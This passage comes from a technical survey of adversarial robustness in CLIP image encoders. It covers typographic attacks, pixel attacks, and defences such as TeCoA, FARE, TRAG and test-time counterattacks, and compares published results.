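Robust accuracy also varied with the user's template, from 8.53% to 10.61% when the attacker knew it. Random letters may simply have lowered clean accuracy, which Li, Guan and colleagues don't report for each template. Either way, a comparison of two encoders should use the same prompts for both, since wording alone can change robust accuracy by two points.

### One encoder, two heads

The most direct way to isolate the head's contribution is to freeze an unmodified CLIP encoder and run the same white-box attack through it twice, first with a zero-shot head and then with a linear probe trained on clean images. The test should use only images that both heads classify correctly. Since a budget of 1/255 would probably reduce both heads' accuracy to nearly zero, it should report the minimal perturbation for each image, along with the margin and its gradient. The margin and gradient would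 show whether a more robust head has decision boundaries further from the images or relies on features that are harder to move.

No such comparison appears to have been published for unmodified CLIP on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The nearest results come from Li, Guan and colleagues, who attached several heads to the frozen TeCoA encoder. They trained the linear head and the learned prompts on attacked images, 16 per class. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255.

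| Head | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Share of clean accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 39.86 | 10.28 | 26 |
| Learned prompt, same context for all classes | 40.80 | 12.33 | 30 |
| Learned prompt, separate context for each class | 37.18 | 9.49 | 26 |
| Linear head | 31.92 | 12.90 | 40 |

The linear head kept the largest share of its accuracy. Li, Guan and colleagues found the same with a ResNet-50 encoder and perturbations of up to 1/255. Averaged over 11 datasets, the linear head kept 78% of its clean accuracy, the learned prompts 65% to 66% and the hand-written prompts 60%.

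This suggests that the text-prompted head adds to the vulnerability, but the two heads were not compared on equal terms. The linear head had the advantage of training on attacked images, which an ordinary probe does not do. The hand-written prompt had the advantage of an encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet with such prompts, so the features were already adapted to them. The shares can also mislead, because the linear head's accuracy on clean ImageNet images was eight points lower. If the attack would have flipped most of the lost images anyway, the linear head's share rises without any gain in robustness. Its robust accuracy was only 2.6 points higher than the hand-written prompt's.

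Li, Guan and colleagues also report that neither learned prompts nor a linear head effectively raised the robustness of an encoder with standard pre-training. A better head therefore doesn't make unmodified CLIP robust at the perturbation budgets they used, but the head could still account for part of the difference between CLIP and supervised models at smaller perturbations. In RoZ, after a rough correction for clean accuracy, the supervised ViT-B/16 needed perturbations about 2.8 times as large as zero-shot CLIP's on ImageNet. If the head explained the whole difference, a linear probe on CLIP's ViT-B/16 should raise its minimal perturbations by about the same factor.

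## Words written in the image

In a typographic attack, the attacker writes the name of a wrong class on an object or over a photograph, and CLIP often predicts that class. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduced the attack two months after CLIP's release. In one example, the word "iPod" appeared eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

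Writing on an image changes a few pixels by a lot, whereas a bounded pixel attack changes nearly every pixel too slightly to notice. If letters cover 7% of a 224 by 224 image and shift those values by half the pixel range on average, the $L_2$ norm of the change is about 51, compared with 6.1 for shifting every value by 4/255. Anyone can see the writing, but most people would still recognise the object.

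The attacker needs only a pen and a guess at the class names, not gradients, weights or a surrogate model. The same handwritten note can fool many encoders because it doesn't depend on any one model's weights, but it works only on encoders that have learned to recognise written words.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

The attack originated in a study of individual neurons in CLIP's image encoders. One neuron in the ResNet-50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50, responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal neurons. They contrast these with a neuron from Inception v1, an older network, that responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings of faces or to text.

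CLIP's training probably encourages the encoder to read words in images. Many web images contain words that their captions repeat, such as the name on a shop sign or book cover, and an encoder that recognises those words can match images to captions more easily. Training on class labels encourages this much less.

Text written in an image can cause a misclassification even if it isn't the class name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a "finance neuron" that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Writing "$$$" on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

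### Class names on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues turned the attack into two test sets for their RoZ benchmark. For every ImageNet validation image and every CIFAR-10 test image, they picked a wrong class at random and printed its name on the image in a fixed font. ImageNet-T has 50,000 images, with the name at eight fixed positions. CIFAR-10-T has 10,000 images, with the name at four positions because the images are smaller.

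The table gives the share of images each model assigned to the written class and the share it still classified correctly. The models use the same heads as in RoZ's pixel attacks.

| Architecture | Model | CIFAR-10-T, written class (%) | CIFAR-10-T, correct (%) | ImageNet-T, written class (%) | ImageNet-T, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 8.16 | 13.90 | 0.03 | 68.66 |
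| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 99.40 | 0.22 | 40.42 | 22.61 |
| ResNet-101 | supervised | 6.49 | 27.03 | 0.03 | 69.70 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 97.97 | 1.61 | 37.76 | 25.25 |
| ViT-B/32 | supervised | 3.73 | 65.12 | 0.02 | 75.03 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 77.47 | 17.08 | 13.07 | 45.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 2.10 | 67.42 | 0.02 | 80.05 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 89.84 | 9.51 | 25.07 | 45.59 |

The supervised networks lose accuracy too, and the supervised ResNet-50 does little better than guessing on CIFAR-10-T. But the meaning of the words doesn't seem to affect its errors. If its errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, it would pick the written class for 9.6% of CIFAR-10-T images and 0.03% of ImageNet-T images. The measured rates are 8.16% and 0.03%. The lettering most likely lowers accuracy by covering the object, since four copies of a word take up much of a 32 by 32 pixel image.

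CLIP's most common error on CIFAR-10-T, by far, is predicting the class written in the image. Written words also produce the clearest difference between CLIP and supervised classifiers in RoZ. CLIP does worse in all eight comparisons, whereas the ranking under pixel attacks depended on the attack, the architecture and the dataset.

CLIP predicts the written class less often on ImageNet-T, where there are 999 other classes instead of nine and many of the names are rare words such as "agaric" and "lorikeet". An attacker who could choose the word would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest. *Less is More* (2023) describes a harder test set, ImageNet-Atr, in which each picture carries the name of the class that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confuses with the true one. The true class usually has a smaller lead over that class, so the writing doesn't have to change the scores as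 much to cause an error.

### Stickers against pixel changes

Writing the correct class name on an image can help CLIP, just as a wrong name can mislead it. In *Pixels still beat text* (March 2021), Fort wrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names by hand and pasted the correct one onto each of the 10,000 test images. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

Words written in the images did not protect them from pixel attacks. Fort could still change the label to a chosen wrong class with perturbations that are hard to see. When a sticker naming the wrong class had already changed the label, a pixel attack could change it again to a third class. Fort shows examples but doesn't report a perturbation budget or a success rate, so we can't tell how much harder the sticker makes the attack.

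The linear estimate from the earlier worked example suggests that the attacker needs little extra effort. In that example, "dog" led "cat" by 0.04, and a change of 0.001 was enough to reach the border. If a "dog" sticker triples the lead to 0.12 and leaves the margin's gradient unchanged, the attacker needs a change of 0.003, which is still less than 1/255. Withstanding a budget of 4/255 would take a lead of about 0.63. That is the largest lead possible when the two text vectors have a cosine of 0.8, so even a sticker that achieved it would barely be enough.

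Fort also restricted where the attacker could change pixels. In one example, CLIP classified an attacked image of a bird with a "deer" sticker as an automobile with 98% probability when the attacker could change the whole image, and with 96% when the attacker could change everything except the sticker. When the attacker could change only the sticker, the same budget often failed to change the label. CLIP may recognize words more robustly than objects, but Fort notes that the sticker's small area could also explain the result. If the sticker's pixels account for a fifth of the gradient's $L_1$ norm, an attack confined to them is about a fifth as strong. Restricting the attacker to a patch of background of the same size would show whether the lettering matters.

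An ordinary sticker works on many different pictures. When Fort moved an attacked "deer" sticker to new pictures, however, the probabilities of "deer" and "automobile" both rose only slightly, and CLIP still recognised the object in each picture. The pixel changes had lost most of their effect away from the image they were computed for, and they had also damaged the word.

### Whether the weakness lies in the encoder or the head

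Goh and colleagues found that the attack also works on linear probes, which don't use the text encoder. They tested CLIP's ResNet-50x4 on 1,000 ImageNet images, writing each text at eight fixed positions. The attack therefore doesn't require class vectors made from text, like those in the zero-shot head.

| Written text | Target class | Pixels changed (%) | Images assigned to the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
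| trash | waste container | 7.59 | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44 | 46.5 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99 | 36.4 |

The researchers searched for texts that work well, partly by inspecting neurons and partly by trying short class names, so these rates are not typical of ImageNet classes. They do show that the attack can work without a text-prompted head. A probe trained on ordinary photographs gives weight to neurons that respond to waste containers, and the word "trash" activates some of the same neurons.

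In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated where in the encoder written words become decodable. They printed wrong class names on images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and trained linear probes at every layer of several CLIP transformers to predict either the object or the word. The word probes did poorly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer, while the object probes improved gradually.

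An embedding can encode a written word without producing a wrong label. The writing wouldn't change the label if the head's class vectors all had the same component along the direction in which writing moves the embedding. This is unlikely for the zero-shot head. A training caption that mentions a shark can belong to a picture of a shark or a picture of the word, so training would tend to align the text vector for "shark" with both.

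Defences that change only the prompts or only the image encoder provide a more direct test. Defense-Prefix, which Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui published in 2023, adds a learned vector before the class name in each prompt. Dyslexify switches off some of the image encoder's attention heads. Attention heads are the parallel units in each transformer layer that carry information from the image patches to the class token, the vector that becomes the image embedding.

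Hufe and colleagues rank the attention heads by how much of their attention goes to patches containing text. They then switch off heads one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, skipping those that don't help and stopping before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a percentage point. They switch off at most 10.1% of the heads. The table compares the two defences on a ViT-L encoder, using three sets of photographs of objects with misleading words attached.

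| Photographs | No defence (%) | Defense-Prefix, text side only (%) | Dyslexify, image side only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.40 | 62.20 | 71.00 |
| Disentangling | 50.56 | 82.78 | 60.56 |
| PAINT | 61.81 | 71.82 | 76.36 |

Changing either the encoder or the head helps, but neither change works best on all three sets. The attack therefore seems to need both an encoder that puts the word into the embedding and a head that counts the word as evidence for a class. The head's training data matters more than whether the head is made of text. Wang and colleagues fitted prompts to clean images, which raised the rate at which CLIP's ResNet-50 predicted the written word on ImageNet-T from 40.42% to 44.86%. Hufe and colleagues trained Defense-Prefix on images with misleading words, which makes a head give lettering less weight.

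Dyslexify, a defence applied to the image encoder, nevertheless removes most of the effect. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, printed names lowered the ViT-L's accuracy by 27.9 points without Dyslexify and by 7.3 points with it. The attack grew stronger when Hufe and colleagues increased the attention that the selected units gave to the image patches, and weaker when they reduced it, which is good evidence that these units carry the word into the embedding. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, arguing that typographic attacks can't use gradients. An attacker could still try several wordings, sizes and positions and keep the most effective combination.

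Dyslexify needs labelled images to choose the attention heads, but *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) chooses them without labels. The method breaks each head's output into simpler features and collects the images that activate each feature most. The images for a word feature have little in common except the lettering, whereas those for an object such as a cat resemble one another. The method then redirects the attention of word-dominated heads away from the image patches. Across five CLIP models and four test sets, this improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% while reducing accuracy on general images by at most 1%. A second version acts only when one of these heads responds unusually strongly, so it interferes less with images that contain no text.

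### Handwriting and newer encoders

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku et al., 2026) tested 99 CLIP-style encoders on 1,162 photographs of objects next to a handwritten sticky note. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered, to separate the effect of the word from the difficulty of the picture. On average, accuracy was 26 points lower with the word visible.

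| Encoder | Training data | Word covered (%) | Word visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.76 | 36.61 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.14 | 40.14 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.71 | 69.16 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIPA version | DataComp-1B | 99.57 | 74.76 |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.22 | 81.40 |

OpenAI's 2021 models were among the most vulnerable, so their ImageNet-T results probably overstate the problem for newer encoders. Model size had no clear effect. The writing tended to affect encoders with smaller patches more, which matches the ImageNet-T results for ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. Larger notes caused more errors.

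Training data mattered even with the same architecture. A ViT-B/16 trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, scored 88.72% with the word visible, while one trained only on the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rated as good matches scored 71.15%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filter passes on the older model's weakness. It may do so by favouring images that contain the words of their captions. Better training in general could also teach an encoder to read better, since the model trained on the larger version of DataComp, another collection, scored 68.39%, compared with 80.10% for the one trained on the smaller version.

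Adversarial fine-tuning on small pixel changes doesn't seem to protect encoders against words written in the image. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including six encoders fine-tuned with the FARE and TeCoA methods. On RTA-100, the fine-tuned encoders scored 31.6%, lower than standard CLIP. SigLIP 2 was the most robust model in nearly all the classification tests. Heatmaps of a few images show that writing still drew the fine-tuned encoders' attention, although less sharply than in standard CLIP.

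The fine-tuning was unlikely to help because it covers changes of a few steps per pixel, and a handwritten word changes some pixels by a hundred steps or more. The patches of Huang and colleagues, which also fooled FARE and TeCoA, were outside the range covered by the fine-tuning too.

Jia and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning makes encoders *more* vulnerable to writing is less certain. FARE and TeCoA were trained on ImageNet images, and they may have become worse at recognising the objects in RTA-100 even without a label attached. The score of 31.6% doesn't separate that loss from the effect of the words. Testing the same encoders on SCAM's paired photographs, with the word covered and then visible, would separate the two.

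## Encoders trained or guarded against attack

TeCoA and FARE protect against small pixel changes, as they were designed to, but give little protection from a handwritten label. Comparing the retrained models with the original also helps locate CLIP's weakness, because both methods retrain only the image encoder and the zero-shot head keeps the same class vectors. If a retrained model withstands attacks that defeat the original, the improvement must come from the image encoder.

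### Training against the ImageNet prompts

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. Despite the name, it is close to ordinary adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify attacked images correctly. Let $u_\phi(z)$ be the normalised embedding that encoder $\phi$ gives image $z$, and let $w_1,\dots,w_K$ be the text embeddings of ImageNet's 1,000 class prompts. TeCoA looks for

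$$\min_\phi\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{s\,u_\phi(z)\cdot w_{y_i}}}{\sum_k e^{s\,u_\phi(z)\cdot w_k}}.$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum by attacking the current encoder. Training then updates the encoder's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats this with each batch. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025) stresses the role of the text vectors in this loss. Adversarial training with an ordinary label layer would let the image embeddings drift away from the text embeddings, and the zero-shot head would stop working on other datasets.

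The fixed class list also limits TeCoA. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is $s\sum_{k\neq y}p_k(w_k-w_y)$, so training adjusts the embedding along the differences between ImageNet's class vectors, especially for classes that the encoder confuses. This does little to preserve distinctions that don't help separate ImageNet classes. ImageNet has classes such as "sports car" and "convertible" but hardly any for specific car models. On StanfordCars, where the classes are car models, TeCoA lowered the clean accuracy of a ViT-L/14 from 77.9% to 50.1%.

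Schlarmann and colleagues point out a second problem with TeCoA. Its loss depends only on cosine similarities, so training can change the embedding's length arbitrarily. This matters for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use the embedding without normalising it.

### Keeping the embedding in place

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses neither labels nor prompts. If every attacked version of an image had the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image, no prompt's score could change. FARE therefore penalises the distance from that target:

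$$L(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

The unaltered image is among the permitted values of $z$, so $L$ also limits how far fine-tuning moves the clean embedding. By the triangle inequality, an attacker can then shift the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the image by at most $2\sqrt{L}$.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine with any text changes by at most $2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|/\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|$. The same bound holds if $\phi(z)$, the embedding of an attacked image, replaces $\phi(x)$. In the earlier example, the cosine for "dog" was 0.04 higher than the cosine for "cat". Both cosines can change by up to the bound, so it guarantees the label only if the embedding moves by less than 1% of its original length.

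Real FARE encoders move the embedding much further than that. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, compared normalised embeddings before and after fine-tuning a ViT-B/32. The mean squared distance from the original clean embedding was 0.161 for clean images and 0.194 for attacked ones. The second figure corresponds to an angle of about 25 degrees, while 3.6 degrees in the worst direction is enough to change the prediction from dog to cat. The theorem therefore can't explain why FARE works in practice. Most of the movement must be in directions that matter little to the classes, and most of it seems to come from fine-tuning, before any attack.

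### What each method gains and loses

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They then ran two 100-step APGD attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the perturbation budget used in training follows each method's name.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 |
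|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 87.5 | 63.7 | 31.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 89.5 | 60.3 | 25.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 79.6 | 59.7 | 37.1 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 77.7 | 57.3 | 34.6 |

TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training. With the smaller training budget, it raised clean accuracy above the original model's. Its lead in robust accuracy is at most about five points on CIFAR-10, which neither method trained on.

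Averaged over the 13 datasets that neither method trained on, the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 had higher clean accuracy than its TeCoA counterpart (67.0% against 60.0%) and almost the same robust accuracy at that budget (43.1% against 43.6%). TeCoA would be the better choice for a user with a known class list close to ImageNet's, and FARE for a user who wants to write new prompts.

On CIFAR-10, raising TeCoA's training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by eight points and robust accuracy at 2/255 by four points. It raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by six points.

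### What the unchanged text vectors show

FARE provides better evidence about the head than TeCoA does. TeCoA fits the encoder to ImageNet's class vectors, so its success could partly come from the encoder learning to compensate for badly placed borders. FARE's training never uses a text vector, yet the same zero-shot head that had 0.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 with the original encoder had 46.1% with FARE's. A head with a thousand crowded class vectors can therefore be substantially robust if the image embedding moves less. Li, Guan and colleagues did the reverse, changing only the head of a standard encoder, and gained no useful robustness at the budgets they used.

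Xing and colleagues added random noise to clean images and found that the embeddings of adversarially fine-tuned encoders moved orders of magnitude less than the original CLIP's. FARE's encoder was more sensitive to the noise than TeCoA's and less robust in their tests.

Training the text encoder along with the image encoder reduced accuracy in one experiment. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on attacked web images and tested it on 14 datasets. With the text encoder frozen, average accuracy was 55.8% on clean images and 37.7% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Training both encoders lowered these figures to 53.8% and 33.9%. The researchers suspect that the training needlessly distorted the text embeddings. Other ways of changing the embeddings might still improve on the originals.

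These results also do not explain why zero-shot CLIP is more fragile on ImageNet than a supervised network of the same architecture. Supervised networks also lose nearly all their accuracy at 4/255 without adversarial training and become much more robust with it. Retraining the encoder can be enough to fix the fragility even if the head caused part of the original difference.

### Web captions and class hierarchies

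Most later methods add a term to TeCoA's loss that keeps the new encoder close to the original one. PMG-AFT (2024) keeps the two encoders' class probabilities similar. TGA-ZSR, by Yu, Zhang and Xu, matches their maps of which parts of the image respond to the class prompt.

AdvFLYP, by Xing, Wang and colleagues, replaces the labelled images with a million image-caption pairs from the web and repeats CLIP's own training on attacked images. For each batch, PGD changes all the images together to raise the contrastive loss, and the image encoder then learns to match the attacked images with their captions. The full version also limits how far the attacked images' embeddings and match probabilities move from those of the clean images and from those of the original encoder.

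The web data seems to matter more than the contrastive loss. AdvFLYP without the extra terms averaged 34.9% under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 32.2% for TeCoA. Using a contrastive loss on ImageNet's images and class prompts gave only 31.2%. Robustness and clean accuracy also kept rising with more web pairs.

AdvFLYP's gains are largest on datasets unlike ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 1/255, the full version kept 50.2% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for TeCoA and 20.0% for FARE. On ImageNet, under 10-step PGD at the same budget, AdvFLYP's robust accuracy was 31.2%, lower than the 39.4% of PMG-AFT, which was trained on ImageNet.

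Dong and colleagues add parent classes to the training task. An attacked picture of a wolf has to match "wolf", the average of several wolf and dog pictures has to match "canine", and so on up the class tree. The method places the embeddings in a curved space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones near the edge.

They trained and tested a ViT-B/32 at matching attack budgets. Under AutoAttack, its average accuracy over 15 datasets was 42.7% at 1/255, 29.5% at 2/255 and 14.7% at 4/255. TeCoA scored 37.6%, 25.3% and 13.0%, so the gap narrowed from about five points to less than two as the budget grew. Their method also attacks the text side during training and retrains the text encoder's final layer, so the gain over TeCoA can't be attributed to the image encoder alone.

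### Penalising movement by direction

Cui and colleagues base TRAG (textual response-aware guidance) on a comparison of the penalties in earlier methods. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the new encoder's normalised embedding of an attacked image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. A normalised version of FARE's loss is $\|\Delta r\|^2$, which penalises movement equally in every direction. Matching class probabilities, as PMG-AFT does, penalises movement mainly along $w_i-w_j$ for pairs of classes that both seem likely for the image. The first penalty therefore covers directions that no prompt depends on, while the second leaves out directions that the training prompts happen not to depend on.

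TRAG uses the text encoder to decide which directions matter. It takes the name of an ImageNet class and calculates how the text embedding would respond to small changes in the vectors representing its words. Directions in which the embedding responds strongly probably correspond to changes of meaning, so movement along them should cost more. If $\kappa_i$ is the variance of the response in direction $i$ and $q_i$ the penalty, TRAG minimises

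$$\sum_i\frac{\kappa_i}{q_i}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i q_i\ \text{fixed},$$

which gives $q_i\propto\sqrt{\kappa_i}$. A direction with four times the variance gets twice the penalty. For each training image, TRAG then averages the penalties of the classes, giving most weight to those that the original CLIP finds most likely, and adds the result to TeCoA's loss. Only the image encoder changes.

The table gives results for a ViT-B/32 trained and tested at 2/255, with two APGD attacks of 20 steps each. AGFT, also from 2026, trains on the original model's class probabilities instead of hard labels.

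| Method | ImageNet, clean → attacked (%) | CIFAR-10, clean → attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9 → 0.3 | 87.6 → 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 55.7 → 23.3 | 73.5 → 42.3 |
| FARE | 56.9 → 23.8 | 78.4 → 49.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 61.2 → 32.1 | 80.1 → 51.2 |
| TGA-ZSR | 70.5 → 38.7 | 80.8 → 49.1 |
| AGFT | 59.9 → 32.8 | 83.1 → 53.6 |
| TRAG | 71.2 → 41.5 | 86.0 → 56.8 |

TRAG's choice of directions accounts for little of its lead over TeCoA. Average robust accuracy over 16 datasets was 26.3% for TeCoA and 35.1% for TRAG. Keeping TRAG's training procedure but penalising all directions equally gave 34.4%. Clean accuracy shows the same pattern, with 49.2% for TeCoA, 58.7% for the equal penalty and 59.6% for TRAG. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining TeCoA's loss with a FARE-like penalty, together with any effect of the different training settings.

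Cui and colleagues also provide a rare white-box test of a newer encoder, Google's first SigLIP model. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 ranked a correct caption first for 88.3% of Flickr30k photographs without an attack, but for only 1.0% under PGD at 2/255. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 82.6% to 0.3%. The task is retrieval rather than classification, but SigLIP is evidently almost as easy to fool as OpenAI's encoder. After fine-tuning with TRAG on captioned images, SigLIP scored 84.2% without an attack and 62.1% under attack.

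### Baselines that disagree

Reported results for the older methods differ between papers by more than the gains claimed for the newer methods. For a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet with TeCoA at 1/255, Dong and colleagues report 60.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. Xing, Wang and colleagues report only 37.5% under 10-step PGD at the same budget, even though an attack with fewer steps should be weaker.

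Part of the gap probably comes from a weaker attack in the first test. The same 20-step PGD left undefended CLIP with 10.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on STL-10, whereas the 10-step PGD of Xing, Wang and colleagues left it with 0.8% and 11.3%. Preprocessing could also matter, because Xing and colleagues found that it greatly affects how fine-tuned models perform on CIFAR-10. Whatever the cause, comparing a newer method's score in one paper with TeCoA's in another is not very informative.

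Testing with a single attack can overstate an encoder's robustness, as it did for TGA-ZSR. Xing, Wang and colleagues tested TGA-ZSR on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 and found that it kept 37.7% accuracy under PGD and 39.5% under a C&W-style attack, but only 0.01% under AutoAttack. The simpler attacks probably failed because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are a poor guide for finding adversarial images. TeCoA, FARE and AdvFLYP were only a few points less accurate under AutoAttack than under the simpler attacks, so their robustness is much more credible.

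Cui and colleagues nevertheless found that TGA-ZSR kept 49.1% on CIFAR-10 at twice that budget, under two of the four attacks in AutoAttack. They trained their own copy at 2/255, so the two copies may differ in robustness. Each attack also ran for only 20 steps, which may have been too few. Running the full AutoAttack on both copies would show whether either explanation is correct.

### Compared with robust supervised classifiers

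RobustBench tests ImageNet classifiers at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, whereas much of the work on CLIP stops at 1/255. Results at 1/255 don't carry over to larger budgets. Full AdvFLYP, which was trained at 1/255, had 50.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at that budget, but 23.0% at 2/255 and 0.65% at 4/255.

The comparison with supervised networks is fairest on ImageNet at 4/255, because TeCoA and those networks all trained on attacked ImageNet images with labels. On RobustBench, a ResNet-50 that Hadi Salman and colleagues trained in 2020 has 64.0% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy. A Swin-L, a large transformer that Chang Liu and colleagues trained in 2023, has 78.9% clean and 59.6% robust accuracy. TeCoA's ViT-L/14 falls between them, with 75.2% clean and 44.3% robust accuracy. FARE's robust accuracy of 33.3% is slightly below the ResNet-50's.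 Later RobustBench entries may have raised the best supervised result.

TeCoA and the Swin-L differ in architecture and training recipe, so the 15-point gap between them does not measure the weakness of the zero-shot head. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for only two epochs, while leading supervised networks usually undergo adversarial training for far longer.

On CIFAR-10 the gap is larger. A WideResNet trained by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its robust accuracy at the smaller 4/255 would be at least as high, which is about twice the 37.1% of TeCoA's ViT-L/14. But the WideResNet was trained on CIFAR-10's classes and attacked on the 32 by 32 image, while TeCoA's encoder never trained on CIFAR-10 and was most likely attacked on the enlarged image, which is a stronger attack.

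### Counterattacks at test time

Some defences leave the encoder's weights unchanged and alter each image before classifying it. The test-time counterattack (TTC) of Xing and colleagues relies on CLIP's sensitivity to small changes in the image. If an attacker's small change moved the embedding to the wrong place, another small change might move it out again.

TTC relies on what they call false stability. As described earlier, PGD tends to leave an image in a region where weak random noise moves the embedding unusually little. TTC measures this with the ratio

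$$\tau=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|},$$

where $n$ is random noise, and treats a low value as a sign of an attack. It then works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, stop and classify the noisy image.
3. Otherwise, start from that noise and take two PGD steps that increase $\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|$, with $\delta$ limited to 4/255.
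4. Average the starting noise and the two later perturbations, with weights proportional to $1$, $e^{2}$ and $e^{4}$, and classify the image with this average added.

The last perturbation gets about 87% of the weight. The counterattack uses no labels and is the same kind of embedding attack an adversary might run. Its budget is four times that of an attack at 1/255, which is large enough to allow a perturbation that exactly undoes the attack, although the method does not optimize for one.

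The table shows the results against 10-step PGD. At 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps instead of two.

| Attack budget | Dataset | CLIP, clean → attacked (%) | CLIP with TTC, clean → attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | ImageNet | 59.7 → 1.2 | 49.4 → 38.4 |
| 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 85.1 → 0.7 | 81.2 → 28.8 |
| 4/255 | ImageNet | 59.7 → 0.0 | 34.0 → 12.7 |
| 4/255 | CIFAR-10 | 85.1 → 0.4 | 81.2 → 28.5 |

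Random noise of 4/255 alone gave only 1.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.0% on CIFAR-10 against the attack at 1/255, so most of TTC's robustness comes from its PGD steps. Another simple defence, test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), did better than TTC on CIFAR-10. It averages the predictions for nine flipped and cropped copies of each image, and it reached 41.4% accuracy, with large differences between runs.

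The threshold does not perfectly separate attacked images from clean ones. Xing and colleagues found that many clean ImageNet images also have a low $\tau$, so TTC counterattacks them unnecessarily, lowering clean accuracy by ten points. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 81.2% both with TTC and with random noise alone, so the counterattack apparently ran on almost no clean images. It also skipped many attacked images. Raising the threshold to 0.4 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 28.8% to 52.4%, but lowered average clean accuracy over 16 datasets from 59.8% to 47.8%.

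TTC can also run on fine-tuned encoders, including TeCoA and FARE encoders trained on the smaller Tiny-ImageNet. At 1/255 on ImageNet, it raised TeCoA's robust accuracy from 18.9% to 23.2% and FARE's from 14.0% to 30.6%. TTC needs a sensitive encoder to move the embedding, which may be why it helped FARE more.

### Later test-time defences

Several later methods try to choose a better direction for the counterattack. Su and Balogh argue that moving away from the attacked embedding may not move towards the correct class. Their method, ATAC, therefore corrects the embedding using altered copies of the image, such as flips and rotations. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) also uses several views of the image to guide the counterattack.

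*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) explores orthogonal directions and reports average robust accuracy 9.8 points higher than TTC's across 16 datasets under 10-step PGD. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adapts the noise to each image's fine and coarse detail. On average, it raised robust accuracy at 1/255 by 52.4 points over undefended CLIP and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

*Backdoor as Probe* shows that the ranking of these defences changes with the dataset. R-TPT adjusts the prompts for each test image, and BaP is the paper's own method.

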